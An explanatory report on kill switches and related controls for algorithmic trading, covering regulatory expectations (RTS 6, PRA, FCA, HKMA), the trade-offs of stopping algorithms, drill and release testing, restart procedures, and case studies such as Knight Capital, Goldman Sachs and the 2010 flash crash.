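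Cancel-on-disconnect does not stop an algorithm that stays connected while sending the wrong orders, as Knight's router did. At CME Group, it would remove most of a system's orders after a sudden crash, but an orderly logout does not trigger it, so staff who log a faulty system out can leave its orders in the market.

When a firm trades through a broker and its connection drops, the broker's systems typically can't pass a cancellation on to the exchange, according to FIA, so the firm has to phone the broker. The broker can also stop the firm's trading, and FIA says the firm should not be able to override that stop.

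CME Group keeps a trading firm's stops separate from its clearing firm's. The trading firm's administrators can see a stop imposed by the clearing firm but cannot lift it, and the clearing firm cannot lift the trading firm's. If both have stopped the same connection, both have to release it. But two administrators at the same trading firm can undo each other's stops, so if a firm gives these rights to both a desk head and a risk manager, the desk head can reverse the risk manager's decision.

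### What a stop can break

Stopping an algorithm can create a new risk for the firm. Suppose a client asks a broker to guarantee the price of moving £200 million from one group of shares to another. The purchases go faster than the sales, and when somebody presses the kill switch, the broker has bought £140 million and sold £80 million. It now holds £60 million more in shares than it intended, and a 2% fall in the market would cost it £1.2 million. Citigroup lost $2.7 million in a similar way in May 2018, when it bought shares for a client's transfer but missed the matching sale.

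Market makers constantly face the risk that a kill switch will stop their hedging. A firm that sells options usually hedges by buying the underlying shares or futures, and adjusts that hedge as prices move. If the switch stops the hedging algorithm while the option positions remain, the firm is exposed until someone hedges by hand. FIA wants cancel-on-disconnect to be optional because, for some firms, automatic cancellation adds more risk than it removes.

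Cancelled orders can also be hard to replace. Venues commonly fill orders at the same price in the order they arrived, so an old order has a valuable place in the queue. Eurex Clearing's *C7* (2024), the manual for the German clearing house's risk controls, warns that the clearing house cannot restore orders deleted by a stop. The firm therefore loses its place in the queue even if the alarm was false.

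Using a kill switch may also hurt other traders. The FCA describes algorithmic firms as a major source of liquidity in the most actively traded markets and notes that they link fragmented markets. When a large firm suddenly withdraws, its counterparties may face worse prices. If several firms use similar triggers, such as a jump in volatility, they may withdraw together when other traders most need someone to trade with.

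RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. ESMA suggests "gradual procedures" for a kill switch at the top level of a firm's systems. This is in tension with the duty to cancel orders immediately, but a firm can do both by stopping the faulty algorithm at once and withdrawing the sound ones in stages.

The PRA asks risk functions to plan for a faulty algorithm or control that halts trading. One of the dangers it lists is failing to meet contractual obligations, which could include a market maker's agreement to quote prices throughout the day. The plan should at least name a second route for hedging, such as another broker, and the person authorised to use it.

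A stop by the clearing house can affect firms that have done nothing wrong. If a clearing member breaches the most severe limit Eurex Clearing has set for it, the clearing house halts trading for every firm that clears through that member. A small trading firm could lose access to the market because another client's algorithm malfunctioned.

### Automatic triggers and human ones

An automatic trigger is fast and doesn't depend on a person staying alert. RTS 6 already requires an automatic trigger in its throttle on repeated executions, and in SS5/18 the PRA expects firms to have both manual and automated kill switches.

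Eight weeks after Knight's misfire, the US exchanges, FINRA, the main American clearing organisation, and some brokers and trading firms proposed automatic triggers at the exchanges in a letter to the SEC (Industry Working Group, 2012). They suggested limiting each broker's total exposure during the day. The exchange would work out the broker's net position in each share and add up the sizes of these positions, whether long or short. It would send alerts as the total approached the limit and disconnect the broker when the total passed it. The broker could reconnect only after an authorised person had confirmed the reconnection by voice.

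The group argued that existing safeguards had not stopped Knight because they reacted to prices, which had not moved far enough. It was right that Knight had kept trading despite those safeguards, but it probably understated the disruption. The SEC later found price moves of more than 10% in 37 stocks in which Knight dominated trading.

A rough calculation suggests that the proposal would have helped. Knight built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in about 45 minutes, or almost $150 million a minute if the pace was steady. A $500 million limit on the total would have stopped it after about three and a half minutes. However, each exchange sees only its own trades. If Knight had spread its orders evenly over five exchanges, each with a $500 million limit, its trading would have stopped after about 17 minutes.

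The same blind spot also causes false alarms. A market maker might buy $600 million of shares on one exchange and sell them on another. Its net position is zero, but each exchange sees $600 million of exposure and stops its trading. The group suggested raising limits on busy days and letting a firm ask for a higher limit after an alert. This would reduce false stops, but a firm that misunderstood why its algorithm was malfunctioning could ask for a higher limit and let the errors continue.

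FIA is more cautious about automatic stops. It describes the kill switch as a last resort, to be used after a "qualitative decision" when other actions have failed or are not feasible. A person may know that a large position belongs to a client's genuine order, or that stopping one algorithm will leave another unhedged. FIA also says a kill switch might be redundant if firms, brokers and exchanges all had adequate pre-trade controls. But a firm often learns that a control was inadequate only when it fails. Before Knight's trading failure, for example, its reviewers had concluded that the firm complied with the market access rule.

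Whether software or a person should trigger the kill switch probably depends on how much trading it stops. Software can stop a single algorithm that has bought more than its parent order specified, because a false alarm does little harm. Stopping all of a firm's trading can leave hundreds of positions unhedged, so a person should normally make that decision, with an automatic limit as a backup in case nobody acts.

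Eurex Clearing's system can warn a firm or slow its orders before halting its trading. The limits are based on margin, the collateral a clearing house demands against possible losses. A firm that breaches the first level receives only an alert. At the second, the system can impose a minimum gap between the firm's orders, from 250 milliseconds to five seconds. At the third, it halts the firm's trading, and whoever set the limit decides in advance whether it also deletes resting orders. The limits apply to a whole firm, so a slowdown would delay its sound algorithms as well as the faulty one.

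### When to stop before checking

The sum that weighed a two-minute check against an immediate stop also works for a kill switch, though a wider stop usually costs more if the alarm is false. Suppose that waiting for somebody to confirm an alarm costs $12 million if the alarm is real, roughly what Knight lost in 70 seconds. Suppose also that a false stop costs $0.5 million in lost business, unhedged positions and lost places in the queue. With *p* again as the chance that the alarm is real, stopping at once is cheaper on average when

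*p* × $12 million > (1 − *p*) × $0.5 million.

This is true whenever *p* is above 0.5 ÷ 12.5, or 4%. At exactly 4%, the firm makes 24 false stops for every real one, and those false stops cost $12 million in total, the same as the loss the firm avoids with the real one.

The least reliable number in the calculation is *p*, the probability that an alarm is real. A firm that has had one serious misfire in ten years cannot estimate it precisely. The firm can count its false alarms, but those counts become less useful when it changes the software or the alarm's threshold.

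A false stop costs more in a volatile market, where an unhedged position can lose money faster, and alarms also tend to go off more often in such markets. If a false stop costs $6 million on a bad day, the threshold rises from 4% to 33%. A trigger tuned on quiet days could do the most harm when markets are already under stress.

An average also treats one loss of $12 million as equal to 24 losses of $0.5 million, but the single loss might use up a small firm's capital. Such a firm should stop at a lower probability than the calculation suggests. The calculation also ignores harm to others. A misfire creates false prices, which is a reason to stop sooner, and a market maker that stops removes liquidity, which is a reason to stop later. Neither harm appears in the firm's own accounts unless a regulator fines it.

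Finally, the calculation covers only two choices, stopping the algorithm or leaving it running during a check. The firm might also be able to slow it. Going from ten orders a second to one every five seconds would cut the flow by a factor of 50, and might cut the cost of waiting from $12 million to about $240,000. Stopping before checking would then be worthwhile only if the alarm was more than about 68% likely to be real. Slowing an algorithm can also do harm, particularly if it is hedging, but it gives the person on duty time to ask the trader what is happening.

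## Rehearsing the stop, releasing changes and restarting

A firm may go years without needing its kill switch. In that time it will replace servers, change suppliers and lose some of the staff who set the switch up, so only regular tests can show that it still works. Testing matters just as much when the firm releases new code, which can cause a misfire, and when it restarts an algorithm it had to stop.

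### Timing a drill

The PRA expects firms to include a testing routine in their kill-switch procedure. RTS 6 requires an annual test of the firm's continuity plan, which covers use of the switch. Neither sets a maximum time to stop, so each firm has to choose one. It can work backwards from the largest unwanted position it would accept. If that limit is $25 million and an algorithm can send $500,000 of orders a second, staff have 50 seconds to stop it.

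A drill should start the clock at the first wrong order. The times below are invented.

| Stage | Time taken | What could make it longer on a real day |
|---|---|---|
| An alert appears | 5 seconds | A filter hides the alert |
| Somebody looks at it | 20 seconds | The usual person is at lunch |
| They decide to stop the algorithm | 25 seconds | Nobody recognises the source |
| They open the kill switch and confirm | 15 seconds | An expired password |
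| The venue cancels the last order | 3 seconds | A queue of messages at the gateway |

The drill took 68 seconds, long enough for $34 million of orders, so the firm failed its own test. The cancellation alone took three seconds, which would have looked comfortable if the firm had timed only that step. The firm should also run some drills without warning, because staff who expect an alert respond faster.

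After pressing the kill switch, staff should check the venue's records for orders that are still live. *Sound risk management practices for algorithmic trading* (2020), from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which regulates the city's banks, lists trading that continues after a kill switch is activated among the events that should trigger an alert. A firm can test that alert by deliberately leaving one harmless test algorithm out of the switch's reach. The HKMA also expects banks to regularly test their fallback arrangements, such as another way to execute orders.

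Most of this testing has to take place away from the live market. RTS 6 requires firms to test how algorithms behave in a separate environment, where they can safely send absurd orders. But the test system may have faster servers than the live one, handle fewer messages or use different logins. The PRA expects firms to document material differences. A few live drills, in which staff cancel small genuine orders, can check what the test system doesn't reproduce. The firm should use only orders it would be happy to have executed, since sending orders with no intention of trading can amount to market manipulation.

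A short run of successful drills is weak evidence that a kill switch works. Even if the switch failed 14% of the time, a firm that ran one drill a quarter would have about a 5% chance of passing all 20 in five years (0.86²⁰). It would need about 300 clean drills to rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Software could run that many in little more than a year by cancelling a test order every morning, but this would test only the switch, not the people who have to decide to use it.

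### Following one order through every system

Citigroup tested its controls one system at a time, so nobody checked for gaps between them. In an end-to-end test, staff enter one bad order at the start and record what each system does with it. They might enter a basket a thousand times too large, override every soft block, and see how much reaches a simulated exchange. They should then repeat the test with the price feed switched off, because several controls may depend on that feed.

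The test also has to start at later points on the order path. Knight's parent orders were normal until they reached the router, so a test in which a trader entered a bad basket would not have revealed the fault. A tester could instead make the router repeat its child orders and check whether anything downstream stops them.

RTS 6 requires an annual stress test at twice the firm's highest message count and twice its highest trading volume of the previous six months. The test covers the algorithms, the kill switch, the pre-trade controls and the monitoring. ESMA accepts that doubling the trading volume is harder than doubling the messages, because it involves the full cycle from creating an order to processing the finished trade, so it asks for reasonable assurance that the systems would cope.

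The rule does not specify the period over which a firm should count its messages, and the choice can decide whether a system passes. Suppose a firm's busiest day had 28.8 million messages over eight hours, an average of 1,000 a second, but 20,000 in its busiest second. A system that can handle 10,000 a second would pass a test based on twice the daily total but fail one based on twice the busiest second. Bursts delay cancellations, so the busiest second is the better measure.

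The six-month window can also make the test easier once the last market shock has dropped out of it. A cautious firm would base the test on its highest figure on record. It should also press the kill switch while the system is at full load, and check that cancellations still get through once the algorithm has used up its message allowance. FIA's *Guide to the Development and Operation of Automated Trading Systems* (2015) says a message throttle should never reject a cancellation.

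### Releasing new code

The best figures on how often software changes go wrong cover finance as a whole, not just trading. The FCA's *Implementing technology change* covers more than a million changes that 23 financial firms made in 2019. About 1.6% of all the changes led to an incident, compared with 3.8% of the nearly 68,000 that the firms classed as major.

Most major changes had gone to a review board, but board approval did not make them safe. The boards approved more than 90% of the changes they saw, and some rejected none all year. Those boards may have checked little, as the FCA suspects, or staff may have withdrawn weak proposals before the meeting.

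RTS 6 requires a person designated by senior management to review any material change to live trading systems before it is made. The firm must record what the change was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. The PRA adds that the testers should not have worked on the code. These checks concern the content of a change, but Knight's technician made a mistake in installing one, leaving one server without the new code. A second person can look for such mistakes by checking the servers against a list. Software can do this more reliably by calculating a fingerprint of the program on each server, which changes if any part of the program differs, and refusing to start trading unless all the fingerprints match.

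Before releasing an algorithm, a firm must also limit the number of instruments and venues the algorithm can trade, its positions, and the price, value and number of its orders. Many firms then release it in phases. In a *rolling* deployment they update one server after another, and in a *canary* deployment they send perhaps 10% of orders to the new version and increase the share as they gain confidence. Knight installed its code in stages, but the trading programme the code was for had not yet opened, so this could not show how the code would behave.

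Pilot trades, which are small real trades that staff examine closely, will catch a fault that affects most orders but are poor at finding rare faults. If a fault affects one order in 1,000, a pilot of 100 orders has only about a 10% chance of showing it, and the firm would need about 3,000 orders for a 95% chance. The tight initial limits should therefore stay in place well after the pilot.

The PRA expects a firm's policy to cover how it decommissions algorithms, and its inventory to show when it retired each one. Retired code may still be on the firm's servers, though. Deleting it can break something, so a firm should do this in a separate release, after checking whether other programs still use the code. Until then, the firm can make the old function reject every order it receives, and developers should never reuse the setting that once switched it on. Some trading systems also arrive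 with algorithmic functions switched off, and the HKMA wants banks to put these through proper approval before activating them.

Going back to the previous version when new code misbehaves can make the problem worse. Knight did this, and its misfire grew because the old code misread the orders still arriving. Participants in the FCA's workshops on technology change stressed the need for well-tested rollback plans. In a realistic rehearsal, staff would install the new version on a test system, let it handle orders for a while, and then restore the old version while orders in the new format keep coming. In a real failure, staff should stop the orders before they attempt any repair.

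### When a change is big enough to test again

RTS 6 requires new tests after a material change but does not define the term. The FCA's *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018) found that firms had difficulty showing which of their changes were material. ESMA's 2026 briefing defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. The first two columns below follow ESMA's examples, and the last gives a fault that a new test might find.

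| Type of change | Examples | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rules | How the algorithm sets price, timing or quantity | It buys when it should sell |
| Execution | Order types, slicing or routing | The child orders exceed the parent order |
| Scope | New instruments, venues or asset classes | A size limit meant for shares lets through huge futures orders |
| Risk controls | Thresholds, alert triggers or kill-switch logic | The kill switch no longer reaches one venue |
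| Outside dependencies | A new supplier, data feed or means of access | Prices arrive in pence instead of pounds |
| Adaptive components | Retraining or modifying a machine learning model | The model trades ten times as often |

ESMA calls it good practice to "consider retesting" after changes of these types, a weaker standard than the duty in RTS 6. The stronger banks in the HKMA's 2019 examinations went further and tested a changed algorithm in full, as if it were new. The same rule makes sense for kill switches, because a programmer who adds one venue to the switch could accidentally disconnect another from it.

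Small changes are harder to police. Suppose a firm retests an algorithm whenever a change moves a setting by 5% or more, and someone raises the algorithm's usual order size by 4% every week. No single change triggers a test, but after 26 weeks the orders are about 2.8 times as large. The firm can prevent this by measuring each change against the last version it fully tested. The second increase would then trigger a test, because the total would be just over 8%.

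The PRA does not allow firms to break a significant change into pieces that receive lighter testing. ESMA's concern is broader, because recalibrations can add up even when no one means to avoid a test. However, in the FCA's data for 2019, firms with smaller and more frequent releases had fewer failures, although those firms also tended to have newer systems. Firms can make small releases and still address both regulators' concerns, provided those releases go through the same tests as large ones.

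Retraining a machine learning model may change millions of parameters at once, so comparing them reveals little. A firm can instead run the tested and retrained versions on the same past market data and count how often their orders differ. A firm that retrains every night would have to automate this test and keep using yesterday's model if the new one fails. The past data should include days of market stress, since the two versions may place similar orders on ordinary days but very different ones in a crash.

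### Algorithms bought from others

A firm that buys or rents an algorithm remains fully responsible for it under EU law. ESMA expects the contract to give the firm access to the supplier's test documents and records, and an unconditional right to suspend the algorithm. If one firm uses an algorithm to generate an order and another firm executes the order, ESMA considers the executing firm to be trading algorithmically and therefore bound by RTS 6.

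A firm with a contractual right to suspend a supplier's algorithm also needs a technical means of stopping it. If the algorithm runs on the firm's own servers, the firm can block its orders at the gateway. If the supplier runs it and sends orders straight to the exchange, the firm needs a kill switch at the exchange, or should insist that the orders pass through the firm's own systems. The firm should include the algorithm in its drills and assume that the supplier's helpdesk does not answer.

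Suppliers also change their software. Most firms in the FCA's study of technology changes did not track these changes effectively, and they complained that suppliers often failed to announce them. Changes caused 22% of the incidents at suppliers that firms reported to the FCA in 2019. A trading firm should require notice of each update and the right to keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

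RTS 6 lets a firm use a supplier's test environment, but the firm remains responsible for the tests. The supplier knows its code best but may not know the firm's limits or how the firm's kill switch works. At a minimum, the firm should itself check that its controls block the algorithm's oversized orders and that its kill switch stops the algorithm.

### What the FCA found at ten firms

The FCA's 2025 review of principal trading firms, which also covered pre-trade controls, had fairly positive findings on testing and release. Most firms had a clear definition of a material change, and some had a process for finding material changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. Firms released algorithms slowly and in phases, often with pilot trades. Many reviewed an established algorithm again before using it in a new market.

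Stress testing varied more. Some firms invented extreme market conditions, others replayed past crises, and some did both. Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few kinds of market. Firms that used algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulations, and some of these firms did not understand well how the suppliers had developed the algorithms.

The FCA's review is modest evidence that firms can stop a malfunctioning algorithm, because the FCA worked mainly from documents. It did not report watching a drill, timing a shutdown or testing a kill switch, and its published findings do not mention kill switches. The FCA may have examined them privately, but the findings do not show how quickly any of the ten firms could have stopped such an algorithm.

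The sample was also small, at ten firms, and the FCA did not explain how it chose them except to say that they varied in size. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, the regulator required attestations, which are formal commitments to fix a problem, from two firms. Even if the ten had been a random sample, this result would be consistent with anywhere from about 3% to 56% of all firms needing to give one. The FCA also said that it had sent no further data requests since the review, but it had published the findings only about a month earlier.

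A regulator could learn much more by asking each firm how long its last few drills took, from the first wrong order to the last cancellation. The PRA already expects its firms to assess the speed of their kill switches, so many banks should have at least some of these figures.

### Restarting

After a stop, the trading desk will want to resume quickly, because it loses business while the algorithm is off. RTS 6 calls for "timely resumption" where appropriate. The PRA wants the firm's procedure to say who may restart trading and what they should consider. The firm cannot leave the timing to an exchange, because the exchange's block may end before the firm finishes its repairs. FX News Group's *HKEX to introduce “Kill Switch” on HK securities market* describes a switch that suspends a broker for the day and lets it resume automatically the next day.

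The firm should first establish what it owns by comparing its records with those of its venues, brokers and clearing members. HKMA's *Good practices on managing operational risk associated with trading activities* (2026) favours matching records line by line over comparing totals for a desk. If a misfiring algorithm bought £3 million too much of one share and sold £3 million too much of another, the desk's net total would look right but both positions would be wrong. An algorithm restarted from those records would trade on false information.

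Staff then need to find the cause, ideally by replaying the day's orders and data on a test system until the fault recurs. If a repair makes the fault disappear in the replay, that is much better evidence of the cause than a plausible explanation. If they can't reproduce the fault, the algorithm should stay off, along with any others that share the suspect component. The stronger banks in the HKMA's 2019 examinations sometimes reviewed all their relevant algorithms after an incident.

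The limits need checking next, because someone may have raised them in the confusion and the counters that track exposure against them may be wrong. Suppose a desk has a $25 million exposure limit and still holds $15 million of unwanted shares. If the restart sets its counter to zero, the desk can add another $25 million and reach $40 million without triggering the limit. The counter should start from the reconciled position.

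Someone independent, most naturally a member of the risk function, should approve the restart. The approver should not be the developer who wrote the repair or the head of the desk that is losing business. Before signing, they should see the reconciled positions, the replay results, the new limits and the test results for the repaired code, since a repair made under pressure is a material change like any other.

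The algorithm should restart at a small fraction of its normal size. In the earlier example, an algorithm sent $25 million of unwanted orders in the 50 seconds the desk took to stop it. At 1% of normal size, the same fault and response time would produce $250,000 of unwanted orders. The firm can then move to 10%, and later to full size, once the algorithm has handled enough orders at each stage and its records still match the venue's. Until it is back to full size, the risk monitor should stop it again after any unexplained alert.

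## What the wider record of incidents shows

The table lists Knight and Citigroup with five other incidents. Six of the seven each began inside a single firm. The other, the flash crash of 6 May 2010, involved the whole market and sent US share prices down and back up within minutes.

| Incident | Origin | Time to stop | Who or what stopped it | Loss | Safeguard that failed or held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
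| US flash crash, May 2010 | A very large sale in a nervous market | About 13 minutes until prices turned | An automatic five-second pause at the futures exchange | Spread across the market | The exchange's pause held |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Old code left on one server | About 45 minutes | Not stated in the SEC's findings | More than $460 million | Nothing cut off the router |
| Everbright Securities, August 2013 | Faulty order-generating software | 2 seconds to send the orders, minutes to cancel the rest | A trader | 194 million yuan | The check on available funds failed |
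| Goldman Sachs, August 2013 | Wrong configuration after a software change | Under an hour | Staff, helped by the exchanges' cancellations | About $38 million | Automatic blocks worked until staff lifted them |
| HanMag Securities, December 2013 | Wrong setting in a pricing formula | 143 seconds | Staff | 46 billion won | No limit stopped the orders |
| Two Sigma, 2021 to 2023 | An employee's unapproved changes to trading models | About 21 months | The firm | $165 million | Controls on access to the models failed |
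| Citigroup, May 2022 | A trader's typing error | Just under 14 minutes | The trader | $48 million | Hard blocks cut the basket by more than half, but London had no limit on the whole |

The loss figures measure different things. Everbright's is how much the shares it held had fallen in value by the end of the day, Goldman's is the loss that remained after exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades, and Two Sigma's is the amount it repaid to clients.

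### Goldman Sachs and the blocks that staff lifted

Goldman Sachs used an internal system to match its own options orders with orders from clients. The bank's orders were contingent, so the software should have sent one to an exchange only after finding a client's order to pair it with. On 20 August 2013, after the bank had introduced new matching software, a configuration error turned the contingent orders into live ones, all priced at $1. The SEC (2015) found that Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to the options exchanges before the market opened.

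A price collar should have caught most of these orders, but Goldman's price limits on options were much wider before the opening than during regular hours. The SEC concluded that limits like the daytime ones would have blocked thousands of them. There is some reason to widen a collar before the opening, when few traders are quoting and the reference price is less reliable. A firm could compensate by accepting fewer or smaller orders then.

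Goldman's circuit breakers also triggered. They blocked outgoing options messages once these passed a certain rate, much like the message limit in RTS 6. An employee in "Mission Control", the unit that monitored the bank's trading systems, lifted the blocks by hand. He believed he had the authority, and nobody objected, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). Staff lifted the blocks repeatedly before the opening and for two minutes after it, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*. By then Goldman had stopped creating new orders and begun to cancel the old ones, so lifting the blocks probably let through orders that were already waiting.

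The employee worked in monitoring, so separating monitoring from trading did not protect the bank. The SEC found that Goldman had not properly circulated its policy on the circuit breakers and that the staff responsible did not fully understand it. A firm can guard against this by letting one person stop trading but requiring two to release a block. The second person would have to agree explicitly, because at Goldman silence was taken as consent.

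Within minutes of the opening, about 1.5 million options contracts traded, covering 150 million shares. Goldman faced a possible loss of $500 million. The exchanges then cancelled or repriced many of the trades under their obvious-error rules, which cut the loss to about $38 million. Those rules, not Goldman's own systems, removed more than 90% of the potential loss. Options trades at $1 are easier to cancel because that price is often plainly wrong. By contrast, Knight's orders mostly traded near the market price, and the exchanges cancelled its trades in only six stocks.

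The SEC also found a weakness unrelated to the misfire. Goldman calculated its use of capital only every 30 minutes, had no automatic way to shut off orders above its capital threshold, and for several months left some business units out of the calculation. The faulty algorithm in earlier examples, which sends $500,000 of orders a second, could send $900 million between two calculations. Goldman paid $7 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings.

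On 29 December 2017, another of Goldman's automatic stops failed without anyone touching it. The Volatility Awareness Control was supposed to suspend a customer's trading when price swings passed a threshold. It malfunctioned while a customer was trading the price difference between two gasoil futures contracts, according to *Release Number 8800-23* from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. Regular drills are meant to find this kind of fault. The CFTC's formal order, *In the Matter of Goldman Sachs & Co. LLC*, also cites the law against giving the regulator false or misleading information.

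### Everbright and HanMag

On 16 August 2013, four days before Goldman's misfire, software at Everbright Securities, a Chinese broker, produced 26,082 unintended orders in two seconds. They were worth 23.4 billion yuan, far more than the trading desk had available. The part of the system that sent orders to the exchange did not properly check them against available funds, so they reached the exchange, and 7.27 billion yuan of them traded. The Shanghai market index jumped by almost 6%. A trader noticed the abnormal figures, took a call from the exchange and cancelled the remaining orders.

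That afternoon, before telling the public what had happened, Everbright tried to limit its loss by selling index futures and funds to offset the shares it had bought by mistake. China's securities regulator treated this as insider dealing, because Everbright knew that a mistake had caused the jump and the people trading with it did not. The penalty was about 523 million yuan, some 2.7 times the loss from the mistake. A firm that needs to flatten a position large enough to have moved the market should therefore call its lawyers and the exchange before it starts, and could include this step in its restart procedure.

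On 12 December 2013, HanMag Securities, a small South Korean broker, ran options software with an error in a pricing formula. The formula used zero instead of 365 for the number of days in the year, so the software treated almost any trade as profitable. HanMag lost about 46 billion won in 143 seconds, or roughly 320 million won a second, and later went bankrupt. Its staff stopped the algorithm about six times faster than the trader at Citigroup stopped the basket, but the firm did not have enough capital to absorb the loss. A small firm needs automatic limits set against its own capital, however good its staff are.

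Unlike Goldman, HanMag could not get its trades annulled, and most of its loss became other traders' profit.

### Two Sigma and the fault that looked like normal trading

Two Sigma, a New York investment manager, uses computer models to choose much of what it buys and sells. Between November 2021 and August 2023, one employee changed settings in 14 live models without approval. The changes caused no burst of orders, and each trade was of ordinary size and price, so limits on order size and real-time alerts could not detect the problem. Whether this counts as a misfire is debatable, because the employee made the changes deliberately, but the firm had not approved the resulting trades.

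Two Sigma's staff had recognised by March 2019 that its models were open to such changes, according to the SEC's January 2025 settlement, but the firm did not fix the problem until August 2023. Some of its funds and client accounts earned over $400 million more than they otherwise would have, while others earned $165 million less. The firm repaid the $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

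A kill switch is little use against a fault that nobody has noticed. The fingerprint check that would have found the mismatched server at Knight would work better here. Running it daily on each live model's settings would show any that differ from the last approved version.

### When every switch works and the market still falls

On 6 May 2010, a fund manager began to sell about $4 billion of E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It used an execution algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 20,000 contracts had traded in that minute, the algorithm would aim to sell 1,800, and if 100,000 had traded, it would aim to sell 9,000. Volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts rapidly back and forth, so the algorithm could sell faster even though no lasting buyer had appeared.

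The fund manager sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. New York time, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. In that time, investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts net, 13 times the level of the previous three days. Investors adding to theirs bought about 50,000, which left short-term traders to buy the other 30,000. Meanwhile, the buy orders waiting in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, fell to about a quarter of their morning level.

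The fund manager's sale does not fit the definition of a misfire, because the manager intended to sell and the algorithm followed its settings. Many other firms acted just as sensibly from their own point of view when they saw prices moving violently, suspected bad data or a coming loss, and withdrew.

An invented example shows how that can turn into a crash. Sellers offer 50,000 shares a minute, and ten market makers each buy 5,000. Each market maker has a switch that automatically stops it buying once the price has fallen by a set amount, 1% for the first, 2% for the second and so on up to 10%. The price drops by one percentage point for every 5,000 shares left unsold in a minute. Bad news then lowers the price by 1%.

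| Minute | Market makers that have stopped | Shares with no buyer | Total fall by the end of the minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 10,000 | 4% |
| 3 | 4 | 20,000 | 8% |
| 4 | 8 | 40,000 | 16% |

Every kill switch has worked as its owner intended, but a 1% fall has become a 16% fall. No firm could have prevented this by testing its own switch more carefully.

On the real afternoon, an automatic safeguard at CME Group, called Stop Logic, interrupted the loop at 2:45:28 by pausing trading in the E-mini for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place (IFM, 2011). CME Group designed the pause to prevent a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, in which one sale pushes the price down far enough to set off the next. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 and "prices stabilized", in the words of the regulators' report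 (quoted in Drum, 2010).

The official slides that the SEC (2010) published later that month likewise date the start of the rebound to the pause. This is a single episode, and prices might have turned anyway. But the fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2:51 while the market rose, so the recovery did not depend on that seller stopping. The pause gave buyers time to return. An exchange pause stops trading for everyone while new buy orders collect, whereas a firm's kill switch removes that firm's buy orders along with its sell orders.

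Pausing trading on only one exchange can do harm. During the May 2010 flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trading in a share after a sharp move, and other exchanges did not. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' early hypothesis that this difference made the crash worse. Orders that could not trade on the NYSE could go to other exchanges, where there might be few buyers. In June 2010, the SEC approved rules that made all US exchanges halt a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

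Market-wide halts are a poor substitute for a firm's own controls. Citigroup's trading error did serious damage, although even the worst-hit national indices fell by less than 10%. The threshold for a halt also has to be fairly high, or ordinary bad news would trigger one.

### Why published cases cannot give a failure rate

Regulators usually publish a detailed account of a trading error because they have found a breach. If a firm's hard block rejects a mistaken basket of orders, there is no breach to punish, and the firm has little reason to tell its competitors about it. Nearly every case in the enforcement record therefore involves a failed control, and this would be true even if controls almost always worked.

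Suppose an industry has 1,000 misfires a year. Its controls contain 990 of them, and regulators publish three of the ten that escape. Another industry has only 20 misfires, of which ten escape, and regulators again publish three. The public sees three failures in each industry, even though the controls work 99% of the time in the first and half the time in the second.

Some failures are missing from the record too. A mistaken order that happens to make money seldom leads to an investigation, and a fault that loses a little money every day can be mistaken for a weak strategy. If the Two Sigma employee's changes had not hurt anyone's returns, they might never have been discovered. These missing failures make the record look better than it should, but probably not by enough to offset the missing successes, since firms make small input errors all the time and simple limits catch most of them.

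The record also lags the incidents by a year or more. The SEC published its findings on Knight 14 months after the misfire and its findings on Goldman's options orders after 22 months. Findings took two years in the Citigroup case and more than five in the 2017 gasoil case. Official accounts of most misfires from 2025 and 2026 are therefore likely to appear in 2027 or later.

The cases are better evidence of how safeguards fail than of how often. One case is enough to show that staff may lift a working block, or that a firm may never connect a limit to anything that stops orders. But the misfires at Knight and Goldman after software releases are not enough to show that releases are especially dangerous. Firms release code constantly, so a researcher would also need to count the releases that went well, as the FCA did in its study of technology changes in 2019. Anyone who uses published losses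 in a model of misfires has the same problem.

The loss figures count only the firm's own losses. People who bought Chinese shares during Everbright's two-minute surge lost money when the market lost the whole gain by the close. Some of Everbright's counterparties later won compensation in court, which is unusual. On the morning of Citigroup's trading error, a fund with €10 million of Swedish shares and a stop-loss order 5% below the market could have sold near the bottom and been about €500,000 worse off a few minutes later.

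Even cancelling bad trades can hurt people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a trader bought options on 10,000 shares at Goldman's mistaken price and sold 5,000 shares to hedge them. If the exchange cancels the options trade after the share price has risen by $1, the trader has lost $5,000 on the hedge and has no options to make up for it. Exchanges try to limit this by deciding quickly.

The sum of these losses exaggerates the cost to the market as a whole, because other people profited by buying the cheap Swedish shares. But the gains and losses went to different people, none of whom chose to take part in the mistake.

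### What UK firms have reported

A count of reports from firms avoids some of this bias, because firms report incidents that never lead to a fine. According to the FCA, the 170 operational incidents that UK wholesale firms reported for 2025 cover nine types of firm. These include credit rating agencies, benchmark administrators and corporate finance firms, most of which have no trading algorithms. If outside suppliers caused 26% of the incidents, or about 44, then about 126 had other causes. Some of those may have been algorithm misfires, but the total doesn't show whether any were.

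Wholesale firms cannot have reported more than 170 algorithm misfires as operational incidents that year, and the real number was probably a small fraction of that. Calculating a rate would require the number of algorithms in use or the number of orders they sent, and the FCA publishes neither alongside the count. When the count came out in March 2026, the FCA and the PRA were planning new rules on reporting incidents. If the total rises under those rules, firms may only be reporting a larger share of incidents.

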